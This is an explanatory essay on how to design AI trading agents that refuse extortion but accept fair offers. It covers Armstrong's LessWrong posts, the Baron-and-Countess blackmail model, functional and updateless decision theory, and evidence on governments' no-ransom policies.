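# Designing AI agents that resist blackmail while remaining good trading partners

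## The design problem: refuse extortion, accept trade

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening to make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Trade is also conditional (the buyer must pay to get the goods), but it leaves both sides better off. People mostly tell the two apart using law, custom and a sense of when they are being pressured. An AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates for a person or an organisation, its principal, will meet both threats and offers, and its designer must decide in advance how it will respond. The problem is to build an agent that gives others no reason to threaten it but still accepts worthwhile deals.

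On 17 December 2016, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posted "Extortion and trade negotiations" on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum. He argued that extortion and trade are hard to tell apart and offered a decision tree that separates them by reference to a default. One reader told him to drop the word "blackmail" and say what distinction he was after. Another, kokotajlod (whose Effective Altruism Forum profile links to Daniel Kokotajlo's LessWrong account), replied that the aim was an AI that others would find hard or even impossible to blackmail and that still "makes a good trading partner". He wanted a line, exact enough to program, between a cluster of behaviour that seems like blackmail, which the AI should not have, and one that seems like trade, which it should. A participant objected that kokotajlod and Armstrong wanted different things, but Armstrong answered that their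 goals were the same.

The wording of that exchange conflates an AI that does not extort others with an AI that others cannot extort. The two may be connected, since somebody in the thread suggested that an agent able to recognise blackmail will also find it easier to abstain from it. But the design problem as Kokotajlo first put it concerns the AI as target. Someone also suggested looking up how the law defines blackmail, since judges have long needed workable criteria. That could help distinguish blackmail from trade, but it would not settle how a target should respond, because a court decides after the fact whether to punish the threatener, while the agent has to decide whether to give in.

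LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page defines blackmail as coercion through a threat to reveal information, and extortion as the use of any threat to get something from someone. But much of the forum literature uses "blackmail" for extortion in general, as Kokotajlo did.

### A threat and an offer, in numbers

A small example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing large-scale harm from threats between agents, illustrates most of the basic concepts. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. This is a threat because she announces a harm and makes it conditional on his refusal.

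Carol, a seller who does not appear in the essay, owns a machine that is worth $2,000 to her and $5,000 to Bob. She asks $4,700 for it, take it or leave it. This is an offer, because she announces a benefit and makes it conditional on his payment. It is a stingy offer, because the sale would create $3,000 of value and Carol would keep $2,700 of it.

The default is roughly what would have happened without the threat or the offer. In both cases Bob keeps his $10,000, and in Carol's case he also goes without the machine. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the bargaining fails. If Bob turns Carol down, both of them are back where they began, so the disagreement point is the same as the default. If Bob turns Alice down and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If Alice means her threat, it moves the disagreement point far from the default, and Bob bears nearly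 all of the loss.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Buying the machine is one, since Bob gains $300 and Carol gains $2,700. Paying Alice is one compared with her pressing the button, since Bob ends with $9,000 instead of nothing and Alice with $11,000 instead of $9,500, but it is not one compared with the default, because Bob ends up $1,000 worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortion, judged only by its payoffs, has the same structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. An agent that compares each proposal only with what will happen if it refuses will therefore rate Alice's demand as a much better bargain than Carol's offer, because paying Alice saves $9,000 and paying Carol gains $300.

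But once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so he may doubt that she would do it. She can remove the doubt by wiring the button to a timer that presses it at noon unless the $1,000 has arrived, and throwing away the key. This is a credible commitment because Bob can see that she can no longer back down.

The theory of such moves goes back to two economists of the late 1950s, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg. Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* is a main source of the idea that a party can profit from being able to commit itself to actions that seem irrational. Filan (2018), in *Insights From the Book 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, counts this among the book's now widely known lessons. In a lecture of March 1959, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Ellsberg described a game in which the target resists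 or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He listed four ways to make a threat plausible even when carrying it out would harm the threatener: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the target unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

Carol can commit herself too. If she signed a contract obliging her to scrap the machine unless it sells for $4,700 today, her "take it or leave it" would sound much like Alice's ultimatum. Armstrong's later post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion, which he simplifies to a demand backed by "or I'll hurt you", with brinkmanship, a demand backed by a willingness to ruin a deal that both sides want. He grants that the two sound alike in these terms, and says the difference lies in the default.

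### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose Alice has armed the timer and Bob knows it. He can lose $1,000 by paying or $10,000 by refusing. If he is choosing a single act, with the timer already running, he should pay.

A policy is a rule for answering every demand of a certain kind, and other people can find out what it is. Paying looks worse when judged as a policy. If Alice knows before arming the timer that Bob always refuses, arming it can only cost her $500, so she has no reason to do it. If she knows that he always pays, arming it earns her $1,000, and it would earn the same for anyone else with a button, so ten such people would take everything Bob has.

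A case from 2012 shows the difference at very low stakes. Someone registered the usernames "gwern" and "gwernbranwen" on a website and offered the login details to the pseudonymous writer gwern for a ransom. The price started at $32 and halved every six months, and after a year the sender would start using the accounts. Gwern replied that anyone who waited out the year would owe only $8, and permanently refused to pay. Gwern pointed out that a stranger can register a name on indefinitely many sites, and that paying for one gives people a reason to try the others. That is a reason to refuse even though paying $8 may well be better than enduring a year of impersonation.

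Governments face the same choice with more at stake. An Econlib commentary argues that exchanging a convicted arms dealer for an American basketball player held in Russia only looks humanitarian. The swap brings a prisoner home, but a policy of making such swaps rewards taking prisoners. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

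*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that giving in to a threat encourages others to threaten, whereas a successful bargain encourages others to come and trade. So the full cost of paying Alice is more than $1,000, possibly much more, and the full benefit of buying from Carol may be more than $300. A commenter in Armstrong's thread proposed defining extortion as a case where the target is better off if others know that it will not respond, and trade as a case where it is better off if others know that it will. This describes well what the designer wants, but it is not yet a procedure, because an agent facing a demand would still have to work out what other parties would have done if they had expected a different answer.

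### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose an AI agent handles Bob's affairs and Alice can predict how it will respond to her. Three designs for the agent give different results, measured in dollars relative to the default.

| Design of Bob's agent | What Alice does | What Carol does | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better act once a demand has arrived | Threatens and collects $1,000 | Sells at $4,700 | −$700 |
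| Refuses every demand of the form "pay this or else" | Makes no threat | Keeps the machine | $0 |
| Refuses Alice and buys from Carol | Makes no threat | Sells at $4,700 | +$300 |

An agent that always picks the better act is a good customer but easy to extort. One that treats every hard demand as extortion is safe from Alice but useless in a market where sellers drive hard bargains. On these numbers, giving in looks like the worse error, but that depends on how often the agent meets Alices and Carols. With one Alice for every four Carols, the compliant design would come out $200 ahead and the stubborn one would still be at zero. However, there will be more Alices once people learn that the agent pays, which weakens this defence of compliance.

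The table also makes refusal look better than it is, because it assumes that Alice can foresee the agent's answer. If she misreads the agent, or set her timer before she learned anything about it, a refusal costs Bob $10,000, ten times what she asked for. A principal who loses that much will want to know why the agent did not pay.

Buying at $4,700 is not clearly the best response to Carol either. If she learns that Bob's agent accepts any price that leaves it a gain, her next price will be $4,999. One participant in Armstrong's thread said he would like his trading partners not to commit in advance to taking 90% of the gains, the share Carol has claimed. An agent might reasonably walk away from her now and then to discourage such pricing, but it needs some idea of a fair split to do so sensibly. If it misjudges Carol's offer, Bob loses at most the gain from the sale, $300 at her asking price,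 whereas he loses everything if it wrongly refuses Alice.

Besides refusing threats, an agent can use surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats towards something the principal does not mind losing. It can also prepare to retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and she still stands to gain only $1,000. The essay raises the worry that other parties may be unable to tell such preparations from preparations for making threats. This is a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to attract trading partners, since Carol may not want to do business with somebody who has such a button.

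### Why software agents sharpen the problem

All of this applies to people and governments as well. Software changes the conditions in several ways, and some of them help the target.

Copying is the most obvious of these. A company can run the same agent for thousands of customers, and a threat that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Alice won't spend $50,000 to find a wording that makes Bob's agent pay $1,000, but if a thousand copies are in service, the same wording could bring in $1 million. Copying also makes it hard to argue that any copy is choosing only an act, because whatever disposition leads it to pay leads the others to pay in the same situation. The designer has therefore chosen a policy, even if nobody thought of it that way.

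Splitting one target into several can also help protect against extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a button that destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten do not coordinate, a threatener can extort them one at a time with impunity. If they reliably retaliate together, each is a poor target, because the threatener can take less from any one of them than from Bob and has just as much to lose. The essay presents splitting up as a possible strategy for AI systems, but one that might not work at all. Copies of one program at least start with an advantage in coordinating, because each can expect the others to act as it does.

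Software agents can also be easier to probe for weaknesses than people. A threatener testing when a human negotiator gives in gets a few attempts, and the human remembers them. With a software agent, the threatener may be able to send hundreds of slightly different demands to copies that keep no record of earlier sessions, or rehearse in private on a copy of the same model. A policy that resists nearly all of those demands can still fail, because the threatener needs only one that works and can then use it wherever the agent is deployed.

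If a threatener can read the agent's code and see that no input leads to payment, a threat looks pointless, and the agent has achieved what people attempt with public vows. This is mostly an ideal for an agent built on a large neural network, since an outsider cannot tell from the weights how it will behave. The threatener may also be a program. For two agents that can simulate each other perfectly, *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two outcomes that seem equally plausible at first sight. In one, the threatener foresees a refusal and makes no threat. In the other, the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees that and pays. According to the essay, there is no obvious solution even in this idealised case, and it leaves open whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target.

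If only one side gets better at predicting the other, that side may even end up worse off. In an argument the essay reports, an AI can predict a human perfectly, but the human cannot predict the AI. The human can then effectively move first by making a commitment, because the AI will see that it is real. The AI has no comparable way to convince the human. If the argument is right, making an agent better at judging other people's intentions will not by itself make it harder to extort, because a threatener who really means to press the button no longer needs a timer to prove it.

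## The Baron and the Countess: why a rational target pays, and what a policy of refusal changes

Alice needed a timer to convince Bob that she would press the button. Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) replaces the timer with prediction. Each party knows how the other makes decisions, and that is enough to make the target pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, presented his model at a workshop on decision theory, and Armstrong wrote up his own understanding of it with Yudkowsky's help.

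Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. He can reveal it or stay silent, and she can pay him or not. Each of them loses 100 units of utility if he reveals the affair, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. The Baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

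Like Alice, the Baron would lose by carrying out his threat, so the Countess has no reason to pay unless he can commit to it. He commits by choosing a tactic, Armstrong's word for a rule that fixes what the Baron will do if she pays and if she doesn't.

### Four tactics

The Countess can give two answers, and the Baron can respond to each in two ways, so he has four tactics. He imagines adopting each one, assumes the Countess will know he has adopted it, and works out her best reply.

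| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not-a-word": silent either way | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | Not pay |
| "Blabbermouth": reveals either way | −90, −110 | −100, −100 | Not pay |
| "Anti-blackmail": reveals only if she pays | −90, −110 | 0, 0 | Not pay |
| "Blackmail": reveals only if she does not pay | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | Pay |

The Baron gets 0 from not-a-word or anti-blackmail and −100 from blabbermouth. Blackmail earns him 10, because the Countess would rather lose 10 than 100. So he chooses blackmail, she pays, and the affair stays secret.

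The Baron never has to reveal anything, so the −100 he would suffer by revealing never enters his result. His choice stays the same even when Armstrong lets him add his own ruin and death to the threat, and finally the release of an unfriendly AI. It depends only on whether he can commit to the threat. Armstrong fixes the payment at 10, but the Countess's reasoning would also lead her to pay 99.

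The Baron can be indifferent to what he threatens only if the Countess is certain to pay. With the payoffs above, blackmail is still better for him than silence as long as the chance that she refuses is below one in eleven. If carrying out the threat would cost him 10,000 instead of 100, a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusal is enough to wipe out his expected gain. A threatener who isn't sure the target will pay therefore has a reason to keep his threats modest, and a target can exploit this by giving in only some of the time.

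### Why the Countess has to take his tactic as given

In its everyday form, the result needs the Baron to act after the Countess, so that he can respond to her and she can't respond to him. He must also be able to bind himself to a tactic, and she must believe that he has done so. Armstrong then restates these conditions for two computer programs:

- The programs have exchanged source code, and both are rational.
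- The Countess can only choose between paying and not paying, while the Baron can choose rules that depend on what she does.
- The Baron expects her to treat his tactic as a fixed fact that she cannot influence.
- She does treat it that way.

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong later added a sketch of the two programs to the post, which illustrates this. The Baron's program runs the Countess's program with each of the four tactics as an input and keeps the tactic that does best for him. The Countess's program checks the facts it has received for the Baron's tactic and, if the tactic isn't there, runs the Baron's program to find it. It then picks the better of her two acts against that tactic.

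The Countess simulates the Baron simulating her, but this doesn't continue forever, because the Baron's program gives a tactic to the simulated Countess, who then doesn't need to simulate him again. The same step puts her at a disadvantage. He searches over tactics and recalculates her answer for each one, while she searches over acts with his tactic held fixed. Her program never computes what he would have chosen if she answered differently.

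Armstrong argues that two agents cannot hold this advantage over each other, because they cannot both be right that the other treats their tactic as fixed. But a third person can hold it over the Baron. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, announces that he will shoot the Baron if he adopts blackmail or blabbermouth, but does not object to the other two tactics. The Baron reconsiders his four options and stays quiet. One commenter thought that the Archduke didn't need this advantage, and only had to make one outcome unacceptable to the Baron and make sure that both the Baron and the Countess knew.

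Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, also has this structure, according to the post. A near-perfect predictor, usually called Omega, puts a million pounds in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. You can't bargain over Omega's rule, so you accept it, take only the closed box and come away rich. Taking another party's rule as given is therefore sometimes right. But Omega follows its rule whatever you are like, whereas the Baron adopts his only because he has checked that the Countess will pay.

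### A Countess who never pays

Now suppose the Countess has a policy of refusal. Her program returns "not pay" whatever the Baron's tactic, and he can read this in her code, so only the third column of the second table matters to him. Blackmail and blabbermouth now give him −100, while not-a-word and anti-blackmail give him 0. He stays silent, and she ends with 0 instead of −10. She never has to carry out her refusal, just as he never had to carry out his threat in the first version.

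Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind all along. In a comment that another participant attributes to him, he says Armstrong may have misunderstood the point, which was only that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. He adds that she could just decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does, and that the most likely resolution is to "respond to offers, not to threats".

Another commenter concluded that a Countess who pays must have a defective decision algorithm, and that "epistemic" was the wrong word for the Baron's advantage, since she knows everything he knows. Someone replied that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably responds to offers and not to threats, so "defective" would describe every algorithm people could then design. That is a fair summary of the difficulty, because a program that never pays the Baron takes one line to write, but one that refuses him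 and still pays the Countess's dressmaker is hard to write.

A blanket refusal also fails to deter threateners who would carry on even if they knew the Countess would never pay. One commenter proposed that she pay only these threateners, unless they, or someone else, had made them that way in order to collect from her. Without that exception, the Baron would rewrite himself as a man who reveals affairs regardless. A critic objected that the proposal left her open to any ordinary blackmailer. The reply was that ordinary blackmailers mostly don't bother with people they know won't pay. That is reasonable in principle, but the policy requires the Countess to know how the Baron came to be the way he is, and she would rarely know that about a stranger.

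The thread spent most of its energy on timing. On one view, whoever commits first wins. If the Countess learns that the Baron has bound himself to reveal, her later vow is worthless, so she must make hers, and make sure that he knows of it, before he threatens. On the opposing view, "first" means little for a program, because its source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including situations it has never considered. (If both sides reason in this way, each may try to commit before learning what the other has done, which can end badly for both.)

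### Refusal without a vow

The opposing view leads to an idea that one participant called "free precommitment", in which an agent does whatever it wishes it had bound itself in advance to do. If the agent does this reliably, others can predict it, and the agent gets the benefits of a vow without having made one.

Two decision theories turn this into a rule. Their usual rival, causal decision theory, ranks acts by what they will bring about from now on. Once the Baron's letter arrives, a Countess who follows causal decision theory compares −10 with −100 and pays. She might well have bound herself to refuse last week if given the chance, because that would have changed what the Baron did, but without such a chance she has no reason to refuse now.

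Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. The Countess's procedure runs when she decides, and in effect it already ran in the Baron's head when he predicted her response. Both runs give the same output. If the output is "pay", he writes the letter and she loses 10. If it is "don't pay", he writes no letter and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and needs no timer or public oath to do so.

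Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. An updateless agent ranks whole policies by the results it expected before it learned which situation it was in, and follows the best one. Before any letter arrived, the Countess expected 0 from "never pay the Baron" and −10 from "pay if he asks". When a letter arrives, she learns something about her situation but doesn't rank the two policies again.

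The same reasoning makes such an agent a good partner in some deals. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him once you get there. A passenger who follows causal decision theory has no reason to pay once he is safe, so a driver who can see this leaves him behind. An agent of either of the other two kinds would pay, so the driver takes it. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* noted that Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, considered people who can see each other's dispositions and favoured ignoring threats and keeping promises. The designer of a trading agent wants something close to that pair of dispositions.

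But neither theory always recommends refusal, because the best policy depends on how well the threatener can read the target. Suppose the Baron misjudges the Countess some fraction of the time and acts on his judgement. If she is a refuser, each mistake leads him to threaten and then expose her, and she loses 100. If she is a payer, he threatens her whenever he reads her correctly, and she loses 10. If he is wrong 5% of the time, she loses 5 on average by refusing and 9.5 by paying. If he is wrong 20% of the time, she loses 20 by refusing and 8 by paying. The two policies break even when he is wrong one time in eleven, and an updateless Countess would pay a Baron who is wrong more often than that.

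### When the threat comes anyway

The main objection to both theories concerns a Countess who has a policy of refusing but is blackmailed anyway, perhaps because the Baron misjudged her policy or never considered it. Paying would now cost her 10, and refusing costs her 100. A critic will say that she is giving up 90 units to follow a policy meant to prevent a threat that has already arrived.

The philosopher Will MacAskill gave an extreme version of this objection in a thought experiment called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one. The predictor is long dead, and you can see a bomb on the left. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box and burn to death. Agents who follow this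 policy will almost always find the left-hand box empty and save $100, so the policy looked better beforehand if you would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death to save $100. MacAskill considers this recommendation a decisive reason to reject the theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper on the theory, called such advice insane.

Defenders reply that the policy was still the better bet, and that some agents who follow it will be unlucky. Others stop using the word "rational" and treat these theories as accounts of what an agent should want to have committed itself to. They can then keep the advice without claiming that burning to death is the sensible choice at that moment.

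The philosophical dispute is less pressing for someone designing an AI agent, since even under causal decision theory it is rational to build a refuser before any threat arrives, if future threateners will know what the agent is like. The objection still raises the practical questions of how often threats will come anyway and how much harm they will do. One critic in the thread complained that the model assumed away almost everything difficult, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do. Another asked why anyone should care about a "superior epistemic vantage" that never occurs in real life. Both complaints are about facts, so it makes sense to look at real cases of threateners facing refusers.

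### Other people are watching

The Baron had one target, and nobody else knew about his threat. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers threats made in front of an audience. Suppose a threatener has twenty targets. If one resists, he carries out the threat, and the other nineteen see that he means it. He may even hope that one will resist, because punishing one target, even at a loss to himself, could get him full compliance from the rest instead of grudging, partial payments from all twenty.

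Suppose the Baron has the same payoffs as before but holds the secrets of twenty countesses. He gains 10 from each one who pays and loses 100 each time he exposes one. If he exposes one who refuses and the other nineteen then pay out of fear, he gains 190 and loses 100, so he comes out 90 ahead. He profits as long as the example brings in more than ten payments that he wouldn't otherwise have had. The countess he exposes did everything right by the standards of the two-person model, and he knows that she will never pay, but he exposes her anyway to frighten the others. If all twenty refused, he would only lose money by exposing them, but once the others have seen what happened to the first, each of them does better by paying.

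Armstrong sorts cases by the number of threateners and the number of targets. With one of each, as in the Cold War, the outcome depends on how credible the two are to each other, and he sees no best way to behave. With one threatener and many targets, the situation just described, extortion is hard to resist. With many threateners and one target, the target should resist even if it suffers greatly, because giving in would encourage others to try, and the threateners have no other targets to impress. With many of both, Armstrong expects several fairly stable patterns and considers the outcome hard to predict.

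Copies of one AI agent can fall into either lopsided case. If every copy refuses and the public knows it, threateners in effect face a single target. If each customer can adjust how the agent responds to threats, a threatener can gain by carrying out a threat against one customer to intimidate the others.

When readers of the post asked how extortion differs from hard bargaining, Armstrong proposed a test. He counts a threat as extortion if the threatener would gain by making it to someone he knows will refuse, and then carrying it out at a loss to himself. He applied the test to a dominant buyer such as Walmart. Suppose checking a supplier costs the buyer $1 and no supplier will go below $10. The buyer checks one who offers $10.50 and publicly turns the offer down, although checking and hiring another will cost at least $11. It loses money on this supplier to frighten the others. Armstrong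 called this extortion because small suppliers cannot afford to stay away from such a buyer, whereas people who can stay away will avoid anyone known for wrecking deals. His test therefore classes as extortion some behaviour that most people, and the law, would call tough purchasing.

The early United States is an example of one target facing many threateners. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million in the 1790s to free ships and crews captured by pirates from Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment. Over the next twenty years, the pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans.

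### Governments that refuse ransom

Armstrong remarks in passing that refusing to negotiate with terrorists seems to have served governments pretty well. Researchers who have tried to check this disagree with each other.

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon publicly said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the kidnappers murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian one. Jenkins (2018) recounts this history in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a RAND paper, and asks whether the refusals that followed have kept Americans safer. David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, had claimed in 2012 that they do. He said kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American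 or British hostages, almost certainly because they expected no ransom.

The best statistical support for this kind of claim comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which analysed politically motivated kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 with a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model describes how many events occur in a period when they happen at some average rate. The changepoints are dates when that rate shifts, and the model estimates them from the data. Because the model is Bayesian, its results are probability distributions over rates and dates. The model could estimate how much past concessions to kidnappers raised the number of later kidnappings.

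They compared three groups: the United States and Britain; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a reputation for conceding, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a University of Texas at Dallas press release, quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gets a hostage back by giving in is "essentially trading one for one", since the kidnappers will take roughly one more.

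The press release presents the 87% as a difference between countries that negotiate and countries that don't. The paper's own abstract describes something else, the effect of concessions on later kidnappings within each group. As Jenkins reports it, the 87% is an increase that the United States and Britain avoided by holding firm, so it is an estimate of kidnappings that did not happen. The groups also overlap, since eight of the ten conceding countries belong to the European Union. And they differ less in their behaviour than their labels suggest:

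| Nationality of hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even when the hostages came from conceding countries, captors won a concession in fewer than a quarter of cases. When the hostages came from "refusing" countries, captors won one in about 10% of cases. Some of those concessions came from other governments. So the study compares moderate rates of concession with low ones, and its data include no Countess who always refuses.

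Jenkins found no sign of deterrence in the raw counts. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. It lists 149 cases with British victims, 143 with French and 108 with German, so the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal, the United States and Britain, have the highest counts. Jenkins warns that an average of about eight American cases a year is too few for confident conclusions. Americans may also be more exposed, because there are more of them abroad and because their country's foreign policy makes them attractive victims. Horner quotes Sandler as saying that Americans will be the leading target whatever their government does, but would be targeted even more if it paid.

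Two other studies support Jenkins's view. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British taken since 2001, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. A 2015 study from the US military academy at West Point, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, concluded that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is within reach. A policy of refusal cannot deter kidnappers who learn a hostage's nationality only after the capture.

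A policy of refusal does affect what happens to the hostage, however. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. New America reports that al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of the eight Americans. Jenkins cautions that hatred of the United States probably accounts for part of the gap. Even so, these hostages are the people critics of functional decision theory have in mind. The policy did not deter their kidnappers, and they suffer its full consequences.

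The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brandt and colleagues estimate how kidnappings respond over time to concessions, while New America and West Point compare nationalities. A country could suffer more kidnappings after each ransom and still rank below the United States. Location may also explain some of the rise that Brandt and colleagues found. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find. The size of the response may vary too. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), a study of 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, found that the share of successful negotiations had a nonlinear effect on later terrorism, so a single percentage may leave out much of the variation.

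Jenkins gives three reasons why refusal might fail to deter kidnappers, and they match assumptions in the Countess's story. The kidnappers may not know the policy. They may not believe it, which is understandable after the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, which he considers the most important reason. A criminal gang can collect from the victim's family or employer. Other groups want publicity, recruits or a human shield, and they get these whether or not anybody pays. In the payoff table, such a Baron gains from revealing the affair, so he benefits even if the Countess refuses.

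The case histories Jenkins collected are easier to interpret than the totals. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was seized that December. Conceding plainly invited more kidnappings there. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to concede, and many of them were done for publicity, without demands. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in both countries and in Argentina, and Jenkins credits these governments' brutal destruction of the kidnapping groups. In the Baron's world, that decline would be due to the Archduke, not the Countess. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, though he admits that this judgment is not firmly supported.

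Argentina's experience should worry the designer of a trading agent most. The government there refused to give in, and the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI agent that never gives in could have the same effect if its principal is known to be more willing to pay, because the threatener could bypass the agent and write to the principal.

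## Judging a threat against a default: Armstrong's decision tree

Armstrong's post "Extortion and trade negotiations" offers the Countess a way to distinguish the Baron from her dressmaker. He draws the encounter as a decision tree. The threatener moves first and either leaves the target alone, which leads to the default, or makes a threat. If threatened, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it.

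The encounter can therefore end in four ways, and Armstrong defines extortion by how the two parties rank them:

- For the threatener, surrender is the best ending. This excludes people who would rather the target refused, such as a bully looking for an excuse to hit someone.
- For the target, surrender is worse than the default. This excludes any deal that benefits both sides, however rudely one of them words it.
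- For the threatener, carrying out the threat is worse than dropping it, and also worse than the default. This excludes someone who would do the harm anyway because he profits from it.
- For the target, the carried-out threat is worse than the default. This excludes anyone who only threatens to withhold something that the target would not have had in the default.

Armstrong needs the last condition because he thinks a threat alone isn't extortion. People negotiating a trade threaten each other all the time, if only to walk away.

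### Alice and Carol on the tree

The tree can represent both Alice's demand for $1,000 and Carol's take-it-or-leave-it price of $4,700. The figures below are gains and losses in dollars relative to having no dealings. Suppose that without her threat to walk away, Carol would lower her price to $3,500, which splits the $3,000 gain from the sale equally.

| Ending | Alice | Bob, facing Alice | Carol | Bob, facing Carol |
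|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob agrees | +1,000 | −1,000 | +2,700 | +300 |
| Bob refuses, threat carried out | −500 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses, threat dropped | 0 | 0 | +1,500 | +1,500 |

Alice meets every condition. She does best if Bob pays, he is worse off paying than in the default, pressing the button costs her $500, and it ruins him. Carol also does best if Bob agrees, and she too would rather drop her threat than carry it out. But her threat isn't extortion, because Bob gains by agreeing and is back where he started if she walks away.

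The contract that obliges Carol to scrap her machine if it doesn't sell makes no difference to the result. Walking away would now cost her $2,000, so she meets Armstrong's condition that the threatener must lose by carrying out the threat, but Bob would still lose nothing. An agent that took a seller's willingness to take a loss as proof of extortion would wrongly judge Carol to be an extortionist.

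Armstrong's remark about traders threatening each other, though, is consistent with his own conditions only if Bob's default is better than no sale. Under those conditions, a true threat must leave the target worse off than the default if he surrenders, and Bob is $300 better off buying at $4,700 than not buying. Suppose instead that Bob takes it for granted that he and Carol will split the gain equally. Compared with a sale at $3,500, paying $4,700 costs him $1,200, and a walkout costs each of them $1,500. Carol now meets all the conditions for extortion, even though her offer is the same.

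### A threatener who loses nothing

Suppose Alice loses nothing by pressing her button. Pressing it is then no worse for her than leaving Bob alone, so Armstrong's conditions, read literally, don't count her demand as extortion, even though Bob faces the same threat as before. An easy fix is to require only that the threatener gain nothing from carrying out the threat. Carol still isn't an extortionist under this looser rule, because Bob loses nothing when she walks away.

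The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay of that name, classifies this as a threat if the employer would rather stay open, or if he is indifferent but wants to influence the vote. It is a warning if he would prefer to close and makes the announcement only to inform the workers. The handout marks the case as disputed if he would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick considers the employer's reasons for making the announcement, while Armstrong's decision tree requires only the employer's preferences.

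The employer who would truly prefer to close is like an Alice who gains $200 by pressing the button. Rewording the condition doesn't resolve her case, because if she profits from pressing it, Bob should ask why she hasn't done so already. If she would press it even with no prospect of payment, his real default is ruin, and paying $1,000 to prevent that is a bargain. Someone in Armstrong's thread similarly said that if another person were going to hit him anyway, he would like the option of paying a little for a softer blow.

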